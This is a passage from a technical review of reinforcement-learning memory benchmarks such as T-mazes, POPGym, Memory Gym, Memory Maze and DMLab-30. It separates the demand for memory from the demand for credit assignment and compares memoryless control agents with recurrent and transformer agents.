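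Memory can still help an agent learn the task, because the agent also has to predict its future reward. Suppose it has the key in half of its episodes and always tries the door. If its value estimate during the apple phase cannot depend on the key, the predicted reward from the door is 2.5 in every episode, and temporal-difference learning assigns no advantage to having picked up the key. If the agent remembers the key, the prediction is 5 with it and 0 without it. Hung and colleagues used this effect in an agent that needed no memory to act at the door but recalled the earlier phase when predicting the value there. Their method then sent value back to the moment the agent recalled.

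Ni and colleagues' estimates show how the two demands combine in other tasks.

| Task | Longest horizon | Shortest optimal policy memory | Credit-assignment length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive T-Maze | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1 |
| Autoencode | 311 | 311 | 1 |
| Passive Visual Match | 1,030 | 1,030 | at most 18 |
| Mortar Mayhem | 135 | long | at most 25 |
| Memory Maze, 15 × 15 | 4,000 | long | at most 225 |
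| MiniGrid-Memory, 17 × 17 | 1,445 | at most 51 | at most 51 |
| Active T-Maze | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Key-to-Door | 530 | short | 530 |
| Umbrella Length | 100 | 1 | 100 |

MiniGrid-Memory is structured like the Active T-Maze, because the agent has to go and look at an object before walking to the junction. A low score there may mean that the agent forgot the object or never learned to look at it. In Autoencode, the cards appear regardless of what the agent does, and the agent receives the reward for each answer immediately, so a low score is more likely to come from a memory problem.

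The figure for Memory Maze is questionable. Ni and colleagues take 225 steps, the area of the maze, as enough for a full search. But for Goal Navigation, another random maze where the agent repeatedly returns to the goal, they give the full horizon because early exploration can make later trips faster. The same reasoning seems to apply to Memory Maze.

### An earlier separation in bsuite

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduced bsuite, a collection of small diagnostic experiments that includes Umbrella Length and Memory Length. In Umbrella Length, only the agent's first decision matters, and its consequence arrives up to 100 steps later, after a series of unrelated random rewards. The result of that decision remains visible, so the agent has nothing to remember. In Memory Length, the agent must repeat an early cue at the end. Only this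 final answer affects the reward, so the credit-assignment length is 1.

Osband and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment on the same agents. DQN, a value-learning agent without memory, did quite well on the credit-assignment tasks but learned nothing in Memory Length beyond a length of 1. A recurrent agent did well in Memory Length up to 30 steps but generally scored below DQN outside the memory tasks. These results suggest that a trained agent can do well at memory or credit assignment without doing well at the other, although the agents also differed in their learning algorithms.

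The recurrent agent's success ended sharply at 30 steps because its training sent error signals back through only 30 steps. The network might have been able to hold one bit for longer, but training never connected a wrong answer to what the network had stored more than 30 steps before. Finding which of the network's earlier internal states caused an error is also a kind of credit assignment, but Ni and colleagues use the term for finding which action led to a reward. Papers often use the same term for both. Osband and colleagues' summary lists "credit assignment" as the issue the memory tasks test.

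Ni and colleagues chose not to use Memory Length in their experiments. The agent's actions in that task cannot change what it sees, so ordinary supervised learning can solve it. In their T-mazes, the agent also has to walk to where it uses the cue.

### LSTM and transformer agents in the two mazes

Ni and colleagues compared LSTM agents with transformer agents built on GPT-2. They gave both networks a hidden size of 128, tried one, two and four layers of each, and ran every setting with ten random seeds. Because they set the context length to the full episode, the transformer could always read the cue directly, which Cherepanov and colleagues would count as short-term memory.

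In the Passive T-Maze, the transformer agents consistently solved every length from 50 to 1,500 steps. The LSTM agents began to fail at 250 steps, where their average return fell below 0.5. Forgetting the cue cannot explain this by itself, because an agent that ignores the cue can still walk straight, guess and average 0.5. Training must also have failed to teach some of the LSTM agents to walk straight. The result shows that transformers were easier to train on this task, but it does not cleanly measure how long an LSTM can remember.

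In the Active T-Maze, transformers had an advantage at lengths of around 100 steps, and extra layers helped them only up to that length. Both kinds of agent failed at 250 steps. In Key-to-Door, extra layers helped transformers up to 120 steps, and both kinds of agent struggled at 250. Four layers were no better than two in either task.

Ni and colleagues conclude that credit assignment was the bottleneck. The transformers had already remembered information for much longer than 250 steps in the passive maze. Their returns in the active maze were also above zero, so they could reach the junction. Ni and colleagues take this to rule out a problem with exploration.

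That last step is less certain, because reaching the junction does not show that an agent often tried the detour. The agents took many random actions early in training, but the rate fell to 1/T. At T = 250, an agent that preferred walking right would step left at the start in only about one episode in 1,000, since a random action occurs with probability 1/250 and goes left a quarter of the time. That would happen about four times in a run of 4,000 episodes, the number listed for this maze. The agents could still learn from stored experience of earlier visits to the cue, but many of those visits came when random actions were frequent, and a single wrong step afterward was enough to miss the goal. Too little exploration may explain part of the failure.

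### Higher returns without better recall

Passive Visual Match resembles the passive maze but uses images and adds unrelated rewards. The agent moves in a 7 × 11 grid and sees only the 5 × 5 cells around it. It first sees a colour, then collects apples, and finally must choose which of three squares has that colour. An agent that remembers nothing chooses correctly about a third of the time.

Ni and colleagues tested memory lengths from 60 to 1,000 steps. Beyond 120 steps, transformers succeeded slightly more often than LSTMs, but both success rates stayed close to one third. The comparison at 1,000 steps is weaker still, because about 30% of the LSTM runs broke down numerically and are missing from the plots. The transformers still earned much higher returns because they collected more apples.

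Return can be a misleading measure of memory, because an agent that guesses the colour can score higher than one that remembers it. Suppose each apple gives a reward of 1 and the correct square gives 10. An agent that collects 20 apples and guesses the colour earns 20 + 10/3, or about 23.3, on average. An agent that collects 10 apples and always remembers the colour earns 20. A longer apple phase makes return more misleading, since the final reward becomes a smaller share of the total and the agent has less incentive to learn the colour.

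Trained agents can solve the task, despite the poor success rates. Le, Do and colleagues (2024) used the same two reward values to test a new memory design in *Stable Hadamard Memory*. Their agent solved Visual Match perfectly at 250 and 500 steps, while the next-best design succeeded in 77% and 25% of episodes. They also report high success in Key-to-Door, where the 2023 agents had struggled. They present both tasks as tests of long-term credit assignment, although the passive version of Visual Match mainly tests memory.

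### One kind of dependence or two

Cherepanov and colleagues acknowledge that memory and credit assignment differ but treat them as one, because both link events at different times. They measure that link by the recall delay, the time between an event and the decision that depends on it.

This is reasonable for an agent that succeeds. An agent can solve the Active T-Maze reliably only if it looks at the cue and later uses it, so success shows that it remembered, even if memory isn't tested separately from credit assignment. The distinction also matters less for agents that learn by copying recorded episodes, as some of Cherepanov and colleagues' agents did. If the recordings show a successful route, the agent does not have to discover for itself that the route leads to reward.

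Recall delay alone is not enough to explain why an agent failed. Passive and Active T-Mazes of the same length have almost the same recall delay, yet transformers solved one and failed the other at 250 steps. Cherepanov and colleagues prove that every recall delay is 1 in a fully observable task such as Umbrella Length, so by their measure it has no long dependence, although the first action decides a reward up to 100 steps later. An auditor therefore needs to measure the credit assignment length as well.

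Their own T-maze experiments show how easily a test of memory can also become a test of credit assignment. They call the task Passive T-Maze, as Ni and colleagues do, but change the rewards. One version gives a reward only at the end, and the other also gives a penalty of 1/(T − 1) at each step. Their description suggests that this penalty is the same whichever way the agent moves. If so, the agent can't use it to learn which move is better, and the credit-assignment length is T in both versions. An agent that learns by trial and error might then fail because of either memory or credit assignment.

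### Results with newer sequence models

Later models have extended recall well beyond the 1,500 steps reached in 2023. *AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) solved the Passive T-Maze at 10,000 steps with a transformer whose context covered the whole episode. *Decision Mamba* (2024), also with a full-episode context, reached 20,000 steps in a T-maze before the graphics card ran out of memory. But Grigsby and colleagues found no significant improvement in the Active T-Maze, which agrees with the earlier 2023 result and comes from a different training system.

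Transformers have succeeded at Key-to-Door when trained differently. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained their *Decision Transformer* on recorded episodes of random actions, labelled with the return that followed. It learned to fetch the key, while an algorithm based on temporal-difference learning did poorly. A simpler method that imitates only the most successful recordings also learned the task. Both successful methods used each episode's known outcome, so the result is only weak evidence that attention itself improves credit assignment.

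Gupta, Yadav and colleagues (2025) argue in *Memo* that attention does help, because error signals can pass directly from a late step to an early memory. In a long T-maze, a version of their transformer that carried only a recurrent summary was much less stable than the original and never held a perfect score for three consecutive checkpoints. This result concerns how a network learns what to store, and does not show that an agent would learn to seek out a cue whose value appears only later. *ELMUR* (2025) describes its results in T-Maze, POPGym and a set of robot tasks as reliable credit assignment, but its main result is also about retention, over spans up to 100,000 times the model's attention window.

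*RLBenchNet* (2025) separates memory from credit assignment more clearly. In DoorKey, where an agent has to fetch a key to open a door, the original Mamba, a sequence model, learned fastest in an 8 × 8 grid. In a MiniGrid-Memory maze, it did no better than random exploration, while its successor, Mamba-2, scored about 0.96. However, an agent can finish a small DoorKey grid in a few dozen steps, so success there is weak evidence of credit assignment over 250 steps.

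In *Beyond Sliding Windows*, Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues (2025) gave agents a small store of observations and let them learn which one to discard at each step. A T-maze needs only two slots, one for the cue and one for the current observation. In both passive and active mazes, agents with two slots matched agents whose window covered the whole corridor. The researchers also counted how often agents saw the cue without storing it and how often they stored it but discarded it later. These separate counts help show where an agent failed.

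In another of their experiments, agents trained in a passive maze of length 16 always chose correctly in one of length 1,000,000. This is a demanding test of retention, but the agents had learned what to remember in a maze where the reward came soon. Training on a short maze and testing on a long one avoids the problem that made the transformers fail in 2023.

Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, still treat that problem as open. They propose to measure an observation's value by how much it raises the expected return of a later decision, estimated by masking the observation in recorded episodes. At the junction of the Active T-Maze, the cue raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 1. The method would discount this gain of 0.5 and credit it directly to the step that revealed the cue. They prove that, with exact values,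 this credit never leads the agent to overestimate the best return it can achieve, but they have not yet tested the method.

They did test a related system for retrieving old observations in MiniGrid-Memory. They first trained agents in a small maze with a context of 64 tokens, then moved them to a larger maze with a context of only a few tokens. Agents without the retrieval system solved the larger maze too. Some waited longer or shorter depending on the cue, using the time signal among their inputs. Others kept turning right and back in a pattern that depended on the cue, and read the answer from their latest observations. These agents had learned to go and look at the cue, but they stored it in their behaviour. The retrieval system's advantage was that agents learned faster, reaching a mean return of 0.95 after 0.59 million training steps, compared with 1.38 million without it.

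## Agents without memory on POPGym, Memory Gym and Memory Maze

A direct way to test a memory benchmark is to train an agent without memory on the same tasks and compare its score with that of an agent with memory. A high score shows that memory is unnecessary, but a low one may only reflect poor training. The POPGym and Memory Gym papers report this test on their own suites, but the main published results for Memory Maze do not include it.

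### Three control agents

Auditors use three kinds of control agent, each of which exposes a different shortcut. A memoryless agent can exploit traces of past events that are visible in the current observation. A frame-stacking agent receives the last few observations together, usually 4 or 16, which is enough for any task that requires only recent information. The third agent receives the current observation and the step number, so it can follow a schedule. Morad and colleagues give another reason to include a memoryless network, which is that memory networks often have more parameters and may score higher for that reason alone.

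The share of the score that survives should be measured from chance:

share = (control score − chance) / (memory agent's score − chance).

In POPGym's Repeat First, the agent has to keep naming the suit it was shown first, out of four possible suits. Returns in POPGym run from −1 to 1. If a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, random guessing returns ¼ − ¾ = −0.5 on average. On the easy level, the memoryless agent scored 0.489 and a GRU agent scored 1, so the memoryless agent's improvement over guessing was 0.989/1.5, or 66%, of the GRU agent's. On the hard level, it was only about 10%.

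Memoryless controls have since become common. For example, *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (2025) includes one in its tests on simulated robot tasks. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) instead uses a fully observable version of each task as a control.

### POPGym's tasks and scores

Besides the card tasks already described, POPGym has two maze tasks in which the agent sees only the adjacent tiles. In Labyrinth Explore, it earns reward for each new tile it reaches, and in Labyrinth Escape, it earns reward only for getting out. In Higher Lower, the agent guesses whether the next card will outrank the one that is face up. In Count Recall, it receives a new value and a query each turn and must say how often the queried value has appeared. Battleship and Mine Sweeper show only the result of the latest shot or click. In Multiarmed Bandit, the agent chooses among slot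 machines whose odds change every episode. The CartPole and Pendulum tasks leave out part of the physical state, and their noisy versions add random error.

Morad and colleagues trained 13 kinds of network with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm. They ran each network three times at each of three difficulty levels, for 15 million steps per run (10 million for the DNC). Each score is the average of the three runs' best training epochs. Each cell below gives the easy score, then the hard score.

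| Task | Memoryless | With step number | Four frames | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth Explore | 0.97 / 0.86 | 0.96 / −0.02 | 0.96 / 0.44 | 0.96 / 0.80 |
| Labyrinth Escape | 0.96 / −0.25 | 0.54 / −0.81 | 0.52 / −0.73 | 0.96 / −0.84 |
| Higher Lower | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.53 / 0.51 |
| Battleship | −0.33 / −0.38 | −0.23 / −0.38 | −0.38 / −0.38 | −0.32 / −0.38 |
| Concentration | −0.05 / −0.83 | −0.05 / −0.83 | −0.15 / −0.83 | −0.04 / −0.83 |
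| Autoencode | −0.47 / −0.49 | −0.46 / −0.48 | −0.42 / −0.48 | −0.28 / −0.46 |
| Count Recall | −0.85 / −0.87 | −0.41 / −0.47 | −0.37 / −0.48 | 0.18 / −0.48 |
| Multiarmed Bandit | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.34 / 0.18 | 0.48 / 0.26 | 0.62 / 0.52 |
| Mine Sweeper | 0.25 / −0.29 | 0.40 / −0.28 | 0.52 / −0.34 | 0.69 / −0.21 |
| Stateless CartPole | 0.72 / 0.27 | 0.97 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Noisy CartPole | 0.52 / 0.23 | 0.54 / 0.29 | 0.86 / 0.33 | 1.00 / 0.39 |
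| Stateless Pendulum | 0.45 / 0.48 | 0.49 / 0.54 | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.91 / 0.83 |
| Noisy Pendulum | 0.39 / 0.35 | 0.47 / 0.43 | 0.83 / 0.56 | 0.89 / 0.66 |
| Repeat First | 0.49 / −0.36 | 0.74 / −0.46 | 1.00 / −0.45 | 1.00 / 0.94 |
| Repeat Previous | −0.32 / −0.49 | −0.34 / −0.49 | 1.00 / −0.49 | 1.00 / −0.43 |

*Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (2023) describes POPGym as a mix of short reactive tasks and long memory puzzles, and the scores support this description.

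### Where memoryless agents kept up

POPGym fails most clearly as a test of memory in its mazes. The memoryless network had the highest average of the 13 networks on five of the six maze levels. Morad and colleagues attribute this to wall-following, which requires no memory and covers all of a maze that has no loops. In a maze with loops, a strict wall-follower can circle forever, but trained policies usually have enough randomness to break out.

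The evidence is stronger for Labyrinth Explore than for Labyrinth Escape. On the hard Explore level, the memoryless runs averaged 0.858 and hardly differed. On the hard Escape level, they averaged −0.245 with a standard deviation of 0.948. Those figures fit one run scoring about 0.85 and two scoring about −0.79, so the lead on that level probably comes from a single lucky run.

*History Compression via Language Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar result in a different random maze, where the agent sees a 9 × 9 area around itself. A memoryless agent averaged 0.16 over 30 runs, compared with 0.185 for HELM, the paper's own memory agent, and 0.05 for another agent with memory. The uncertainty ranges of the memoryless agent and HELM overlap.

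In Higher Lower, a simple calculation explains the small gap. Suppose the game uses one 52-card deck, a wrong guess loses as much as a right one gains, and a tie scores zero. A memoryless agent should guess "higher" when the current card is below the middle rank and "lower" when it is above. If the current card has rank r, from 1 to 13, the expected reward per guess is 4·|14 − 2r|/51, which averages 336/663, or about 0.507, over all ranks. The trained memoryless agent scored 0.505 on the easy level. The GRU agent scored 0.529, so any gain from counting cards was about 0.02.

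### Where every agent did badly

A small gap in scores can also mean that none of the networks learned the task. On the hard level of Concentration, all 13 networks scored between −0.85 and −0.83. On the hard level of Autoencode, they scored between −0.49 and −0.45, close to the −0.5 expected from guessing. The rules of Autoencode require an agent to remember the whole sequence of cards, so the similar scores do not show that an agent can solve it without memory. Morad and colleagues suspect that the problem is PPO itself, because such different networks earned nearly the same reward.

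A later result suggests that PPO alone is not the cause. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) trained one kind of recurrent network on Autoencode, Concentration, Count Recall, Higher Lower and Repeat First, using PPO and two streaming algorithms, which learn from each step as it arrives. Each streaming algorithm beat a memoryless network on four of the five tasks. Together they solved all five and recovered PPO's performance, which implies that PPO also worked on Autoencode and Concentration. One streaming algorithm learned those two tasks and the other did not, so the choice of algorithm can determine whether an agent with memory learns a task.

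### What the clock and the short window reveal

The step number helped most in Count Recall. On the easy level, it raised the memoryless agent's score from −0.85 to −0.41, though a GRU reached 0.18 and an LSTM 0.51. On the medium level, the memoryless agent with the step number scored −0.519, the best of all 13 networks, and on the hard level it tied for first. A likely reason is that counts grow with time. If there are m equally common values, each has appeared about t/m times by step t, so an agent that knows t can make a reasonable guess without counting. The recurrent agents' scores on the medium and hard levels are therefore not evidence that they remembered anything beyond the elapsed time.

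The clock also raised the score on easy CartPole from 0.72 to 0.97. Morad and colleagues call this "entirely unexpected", because the time alone does not give the cart's position. They recommend the clock as a standard baseline.

An agent given the last four frames matched the GRU to within about 0.01 at every level of Stateless CartPole and Stateless Pendulum. These tasks require memory of only the last few steps, as their designers intended.

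The agent's score of 0.997 on Repeat First is more surprising. An easy episode lasts 51 steps, and after the first few steps a four-frame window no longer contains the first card. Without another source of information, the agent would be guessing and would score about −0.5. The later cards are random, so only the agent's own answers could have preserved the suit, as in the two-step solution described earlier. The agents in these runs must therefore have received their last action as an input.

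On the medium and hard levels, the same agent fell to −0.47 and −0.45. The copying rule still works there in principle, even for a memoryless agent, but training did not find it or could not keep it stable over hundreds of steps. The hard level's scores, −0.36 without memory and 0.94 for the GRU, show that the GRU has a practical advantage, but they do not prove that the task requires long-term memory.

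Morad and colleagues chose one set of settings by trial and error on Repeat First and Repeat Previous and used it for every network and task. The settings were not designed to favour agents with or without memory, but they were only roughly tuned. Better tuning might raise any of the memoryless scores. It could also improve the memory networks and widen the gaps. S4D, a memory network that had done well in supervised learning, was unstable and averaged less than the memoryless agent.

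### The ranking of GRUs above linear transformers

POPGym's best-known finding is that the GRU, a 2014 design, beat newer networks, including two linear transformers, FART and FWP. Linear transformers replace ordinary attention with a running sum of past inputs, so their memory does not grow with the episode. Averaged over all tasks, the GRU scored 0.349, FART 0.138 and FWP 0.112.

Almost half of the GRU's lead over FART comes from the six maze levels, according to Morad and colleagues' per-task scores. On the easy level of Labyrinth Escape, the GRU scored 0.959, the memoryless agent 0.961 and FART −0.043. Forgetting cannot explain FART's failure there, because the task does not require memory. More likely, its training went wrong. The GRU still leads in the averages that Morad and colleagues give without the mazes, with 0.326 to FART's 0.202.

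The remaining lead is not mainly due to long-term memory either. About a third of it comes from four levels, the easy level of Repeat Previous and the three levels of Stateless Pendulum, where the agent with four frames did as well as the GRU. Only about 2% comes from Repeat First, where FART scored 0.867 on the hard level against the GRU's 0.940. So the GRU was the safer choice under these training conditions, but the ranking is weak evidence of which design retains information for longer. Without the mazes, the agent with four frames averaged 0.177, not far below the linear transformers. The TCN, another network with a four-step window, averaged 0.219, which was higher than the linear transformers.

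### Memory Gym with the answers in view

Pleines and colleagues, who designed Memory Gym, ran a stricter version of the test. They trained PPO agents with no memory, with 4 or 16 stacked frames, or with a clock, five times each. They used both simplified tasks and tasks that hide the important information. Comparing the two sets of scores helps show what the memory is for.

In Mortar Mayhem, the agent watches ten movement commands appear one after another and then has to carry them out in order. Each correct move earns a reward of 0.1, and the first mistake ends the episode. In the simplified version, Mortar Mayhem Act Grid, the agent moves one tile at a time and its observation always includes the complete list of commands. The agent doesn't have to memorise the commands, but it still has to know which one comes next.

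The memoryless agent failed even here. Of the 10 commands, the frame-stacking agents completed about 4.7 and 7.3, and the agent with a clock completed 9.6. The clock helps because the commands follow a fixed schedule. Under the listed settings, a new command is due every 8 steps, so at step t, counting from 0, the agent should follow command ⌊t/8⌋ + 1 (rounding t/8 down). At step 20, for example, that is command 3. An agent with a clock can therefore work out its place in the list from the current observation, without having to keep track of it as the other agents must.

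In the full Mortar Mayhem task, where the list disappears after the first viewing, only the GRU and a transformer agent, Transformer-XL, were effective. Each command takes 4 steps to show, so the ten commands take about 40 steps, and the agent acts on the first one only after seeing the last. No command is still in a 16-frame window when it falls due. An agent with a clock would know that it is time for command 3 but not what command 3 was. The agent cannot move while it watches, so it cannot store the list in its position, as the agent in the wide corridor did with its cue. It also gets no second try, because a mistake ends the episode. The evidence that Mortar Mayhem requires memory therefore includes its rules as well as the low scores of a few baselines.

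### Mystery Path and repeated attempts

In Mystery Path, the agent has to follow an invisible path. Each time it steps off, it returns to the start, so it does best if it remembers the route so far and where it fell. The simplified version uses single-tile moves and shows the start and the goal, which the full task hides.

With the start and goal visible, the memoryless agent succeeded in about 29% of episodes, the agent with four frames in 42% and the agent with a clock in 49%. Sixteen frames were enough for an effective policy. When the start and goal were hidden, the controls again performed much worse than the GRU and Transformer-XL.

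The memoryless agent may partly succeed because it can try again, as in the corridor with two doors. Falling off carries no penalty, an episode lasts up to 128 steps, and the visible goal shows roughly where to go, so an agent that acts with some randomness can keep trying. A clock probably helps by making later attempts differ from earlier ones. Without it, an agent back at the start sees the same thing it saw before its fall and is likely to repeat its mistake. With it, the agent can learn a fixed sequence of guesses, such as turning left in the first twenty steps and right in the next twenty. This explanation fits the scores, but Pleines and colleagues did not test it.

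In the third task, Searing Spotlights, the agent crosses a dark room to collect a coin and reach an exit while avoiding moving lights. The controls had limited success even though the task was not simplified. The observation includes the agent's last action, its remaining health and whether it has just earned a reward. The lights also sometimes reveal the agent's position.

Pleines and colleagues did not tune the controls, so the low scores are weaker evidence. An LSTM agent, which had memory but was also untuned, completed only 2.2 commands in the full Mortar Mayhem. A tuned GRU completed 4.2 to 6.2. Transformer-XL completed all ten, but only with an extra training objective that made it reconstruct its observations.

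Training settings can even make memory look harmful. When Pleines and colleagues made everything in Searing Spotlights visible, a memoryless agent succeeded in 96% of episodes, while a GRU agent, which has memory, succeeded in 43% with the same older settings. Turning off one normalisation step in PPO raised the GRU agent's success rate to 100%.

### Longer lists in the endless tasks

Memory Gym also has endless versions, which grow harder until the agent fails. In Endless Mortar Mayhem, the agent sees one command and carries it out, then sees a second and carries out both, and so on. The GRU agents averaged up to 115 executed commands, and the Transformer-XL agents about 17. The GRU agents also had higher final averages in Endless Mystery Path (26 tiles versus 20) and Endless Searing Spotlights (23.9 coins versus 6.7).

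The GRU's figure of 115 seems to count all the commands it carried out, including repeats, rather than the length of the list it remembered. After k complete rounds, an agent has carried out 1 + 2 + … + k = k(k + 1)/2 commands. Fourteen rounds make 105 and fifteen make 120, so 115 corresponds to a list of about 14 commands, and the Transformer-XL agents' 17 to a list of about 5. The episode lengths fit this reading. At 24 steps per command, 115 commands take 2,760 steps, and Pleines and colleagues report episodes of somewhat over 3,000 steps. Building up to a list of 115 would take about 160,000.

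Fourteen commands is still more than the six or so that the GRU managed in the finite task. The agent also rehearses the whole list in every round, so it can refresh each command by carrying it out. Transformer-XL managed ten commands in the finite task but only about five here. The GRU therefore did better than Transformer-XL in this version and worse in the finite one, perhaps because the two versions differ in both how the agent is trained and what it must retain.

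Pleines and colleagues ran the memoryless, frame-stacking and clock agents only on the finite tasks. In Endless Mystery Path, though, an agent cannot get through by endless guessing, because falling off at the same place twice ends the episode.

### Memory Maze and the missing control

In Memory Maze, a coloured border around the image indicates which object the agent must find. The agent earns 1 point for touching that object and then gets a new, randomly chosen target. The walls and objects stay in place throughout the episode. Pasukonis and colleagues compared agents with one experienced human player and with an oracle, which has access to the whole layout from the start and always takes the shortest path.

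The highest scores come from Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026), in *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They took R2I, an agent that learns to predict its environment and plans with those predictions, and kept training it on its own observations during each test episode. IMPALA, the comparison agent in the table, is recurrent and makes no such predictions. Both agents trained for 400 million steps.

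| Maze | Objects | Steps per episode | Oracle | Human | IMPALA | R2I with test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 | 3 | 1,000 | 34.8 | 26.4 | 26.5 | 33.8 |
| 11 × 11 | 4 | 2,000 | 58.0 | 44.3 | 35.0 | 52.4 |
| 13 × 13 | 5 | 3,000 | 74.5 | 55.5 | 36.5 | 63.0 |
| 15 × 15 | 6 | 4,000 | 87.7 | 67.7 | 27.5 | 54.1 |

The new agent beats the human player in the three smaller mazes but not in the largest. Neither paper reports results for a memoryless agent on this game. Pasukonis and colleagues argue, without giving a figure, that such an agent would have to explore at random until it saw the target and would take several times as long to find it.

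Ni and colleagues assumed that 225 steps are enough to search the whole of the largest maze, which allows a rough estimate of how an agent without memory would score there. In 4,000 steps, it would find about 18 objects if it needed a full search for every target, and about 36 if it found each target halfway through on average. That is 20% to 40% of the oracle's score. The true share is probably lower, because the agent would revisit places it had already searched and spend some steps turning. IMPALA's score of 27.5 is between 18 and 36, so that score alone is weak evidence that it remembers the maze. R2I with test-time training found an object every 74 steps, which is hard to explain by a fresh search each time.

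Pasukonis and colleagues measured how much a single image reveals about where the objects are, but only in a prediction task. They trained networks to predict the objects' positions from either the current image or the internal state of a recurrent model. Compared with always guessing the average position, using the current image reduced the squared error by 28% in the smallest maze and 13% in the largest. The best recurrent model reduced it by 74% and 48%. A memoryless agent would therefore have some information about where to go, mostly when the target is in view, but much less in a large maze.

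*Perception into Imagination* (2026) comes closer to separating the two cases during play. It distinguishes arrivals at objects the agent could see from arrivals at objects it had to remember, and measures how strongly the agent's model anticipated the reward in each case. In the 9 × 9 maze, anticipation was 0.482 for visible objects and 0.154 for remembered ones. When the model could use stored facts directly to predict reward, the figures rose to 0.679 and 0.587. These numbers show that the model used what it had stored, but they don't measure what share of the points came from each kind of arrival.

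Other evidence suggests that memory matters in these mazes. The human player collected rewards slowly at first and then faster, as someone learning the layout would be expected to. A fixed memoryless policy would not be expected to speed up. When Pasukonis and colleagues also trained the Dreamer agent to predict where the objects were, its score in the 11 × 11 maze rose from 31.4 to 44.5.

Burchi and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison in a two-dimensional version of the largest maze. When R2I trained during the episode on old data alone, its score stayed at about 172. Adding observations from the current episode raised it to 244, above the human player's 201, so the benefit came from information about that particular maze. In the original 3D maze, the advantage of this test-time training grew over the episode, reaching 54% more reward per step by the end.

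A memoryless baseline would still help in judging agents with middling scores, and training one would take little compute. Pasukonis and colleagues trained IMPALA for 100 million steps in 20 hours, using one GPU and 128 parallel environments, and the same setup could train a version without the LSTM.

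## What agents do in DeepMind Lab tasks

Researchers have used DeepMind Lab's 3D levels as memory tests since 2016 but have published few scores for memoryless agents on them. More of the evidence comes from agents' behaviour, such as how quickly they return to a place they have already found. Some agents remembered where the goal was, while others scored well by searching efficiently or by using a maze layout they had learned in training.

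### What the levels require

In Select Nonmatching Object, the agent sees an object in one room and then, in another room, has to pick the object that differs from it. In Watermaze, the agent searches a pool for a hidden platform and can return sooner if it remembers the platform's location. In goal-finding mazes, the agent gets a reward for reaching a goal, then is moved to a starting point and must find the same goal again.

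How much an agent has to remember in such a maze depends on what changes between episodes. If the walls and the goal never move, training can store the way to the goal in the network's weights. If only the goal moves, the agent has to remember one location. Mirowski and colleagues divide their small maze into 50 locations and their large one into 135, so remembering the goal's location takes at most about six bits in the small maze and seven in the large one. If the walls change too, the agent also has to remember the routes it has explored.

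TensorFlow's dataset catalogue recommends its DeepMind Lab data for training models with memory. The data includes recordings from Select Nonmatching Object and Watermaze, but also from Seekavoid Arena, where the agent collects apples and melons and avoids lemons on a map that never changes.

### Eight memory levels and 22 reactive levels

DMLab-30 is a set of 30 DeepMind Lab levels. *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (Parisotto, Song and colleagues, 2019) sorts eight into a memory group and the other 22 into a reactive group. The memory group consists of Select Nonmatching Object, Watermaze and six levels in which the agent explores to find goals or rewarding objects. The reactive group includes laser-tag games and language tasks.

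Parisotto and colleagues give no rule for dividing the levels into reactive and memory groups and no measurements to support the division, and some of their choices are hard to explain. They call Arbitrary Visuomotor Mapping reactive, yet note that earlier researchers had used it specifically to show how well the MERLIN agent could use its external memory. The reactive group also contains Continuous Recognition and Sequential Comparison, which, judging by their names, seem to require the agent to compare what it sees now with what it saw before. The fact that a level is in the memory group is therefore weak evidence that agents need memory to solve it.

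Parisotto and colleagues used the split to evaluate a new design, the gated transformer. A standard transformer layer adds its output to its input. In the gated version, the network learns how much of each to pass on, and at first it passes on mostly the input. Early in training, the agent therefore acts almost as if it had no memory. They suggest that this helps it learn basic movement before learning to use its memory.

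The gated transformer averaged 117.6 over all 30 levels, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a human scores 100. An LSTM averaged 99.3 and an ordinary transformer averaged 5.0. In the learning curves, the gated transformer's lead over the LSTM is large in the memory group and small in the reactive group, as one would expect if it made better use of the past.

The comparison has weaknesses. The gated transformer had 66.4 million parameters, while the LSTM had 9.25 million. A thinner transformer with 22.4 million still scored 111.5, so size probably explains only part of the lead. Capping each level's score at 100 shrinks the lead from 18.3 points to 5.1, so most of it comes from scores above the human level. Parisotto and colleagues also trained no memoryless agent, so their results do not show how much of either group an agent can solve without memory.

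### Returning to a goal in known and unseen mazes

In *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) tested whether an agent learns a maze's layout during an episode and uses it to return to the goal. They trained a recurrent agent based on one by Mirowski and colleagues. Besides choosing actions, the agent learns to predict distances in the image and to recognise when it has returned to a place.

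The agents trained on up to 1,000 randomly generated mazes and were tested on 100 others. An episode lasted 1,200 steps. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the goal and 1 point for each apple, and a penalty of 0.2 discouraged it from moving along the walls. Each time it reached the goal, it started again in the same maze with the goal in the same place. In most experiments, it restarted from a new random place.

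If the agent first reaches the goal at step τ₁ and makes its last visit, number N, at step τ_N, the measure of memory is

first search time / average later search time = τ₁ / [(τ_N − τ₁)/(N − 1)].

For example, if an agent first reaches the goal at step 300 and makes three more visits by step 900, the later visits take an average of 200 steps each, so its ratio is 300/200, or 1.5. A ratio above 1 means that later visits were faster on average. Dhiman and colleagues also compared the distance the agent travelled after its first visit with the length of the shortest route.

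| Goal between episodes | Start | Mazes | Later visits | Later routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | One, used for training and testing | As fast as the first | Near the shortest |
| Fixed | Random | One, used for training and testing | As fast as the first | Near the shortest |
| Random | Fixed | One, used for training and testing | Faster | Longer than necessary |
| Random | Random | One, used for training and testing | Faster | Longer than necessary |
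| Random | Random | Trained on 1,000, tested on 10 of them | About as fast as the first | Much longer than necessary |
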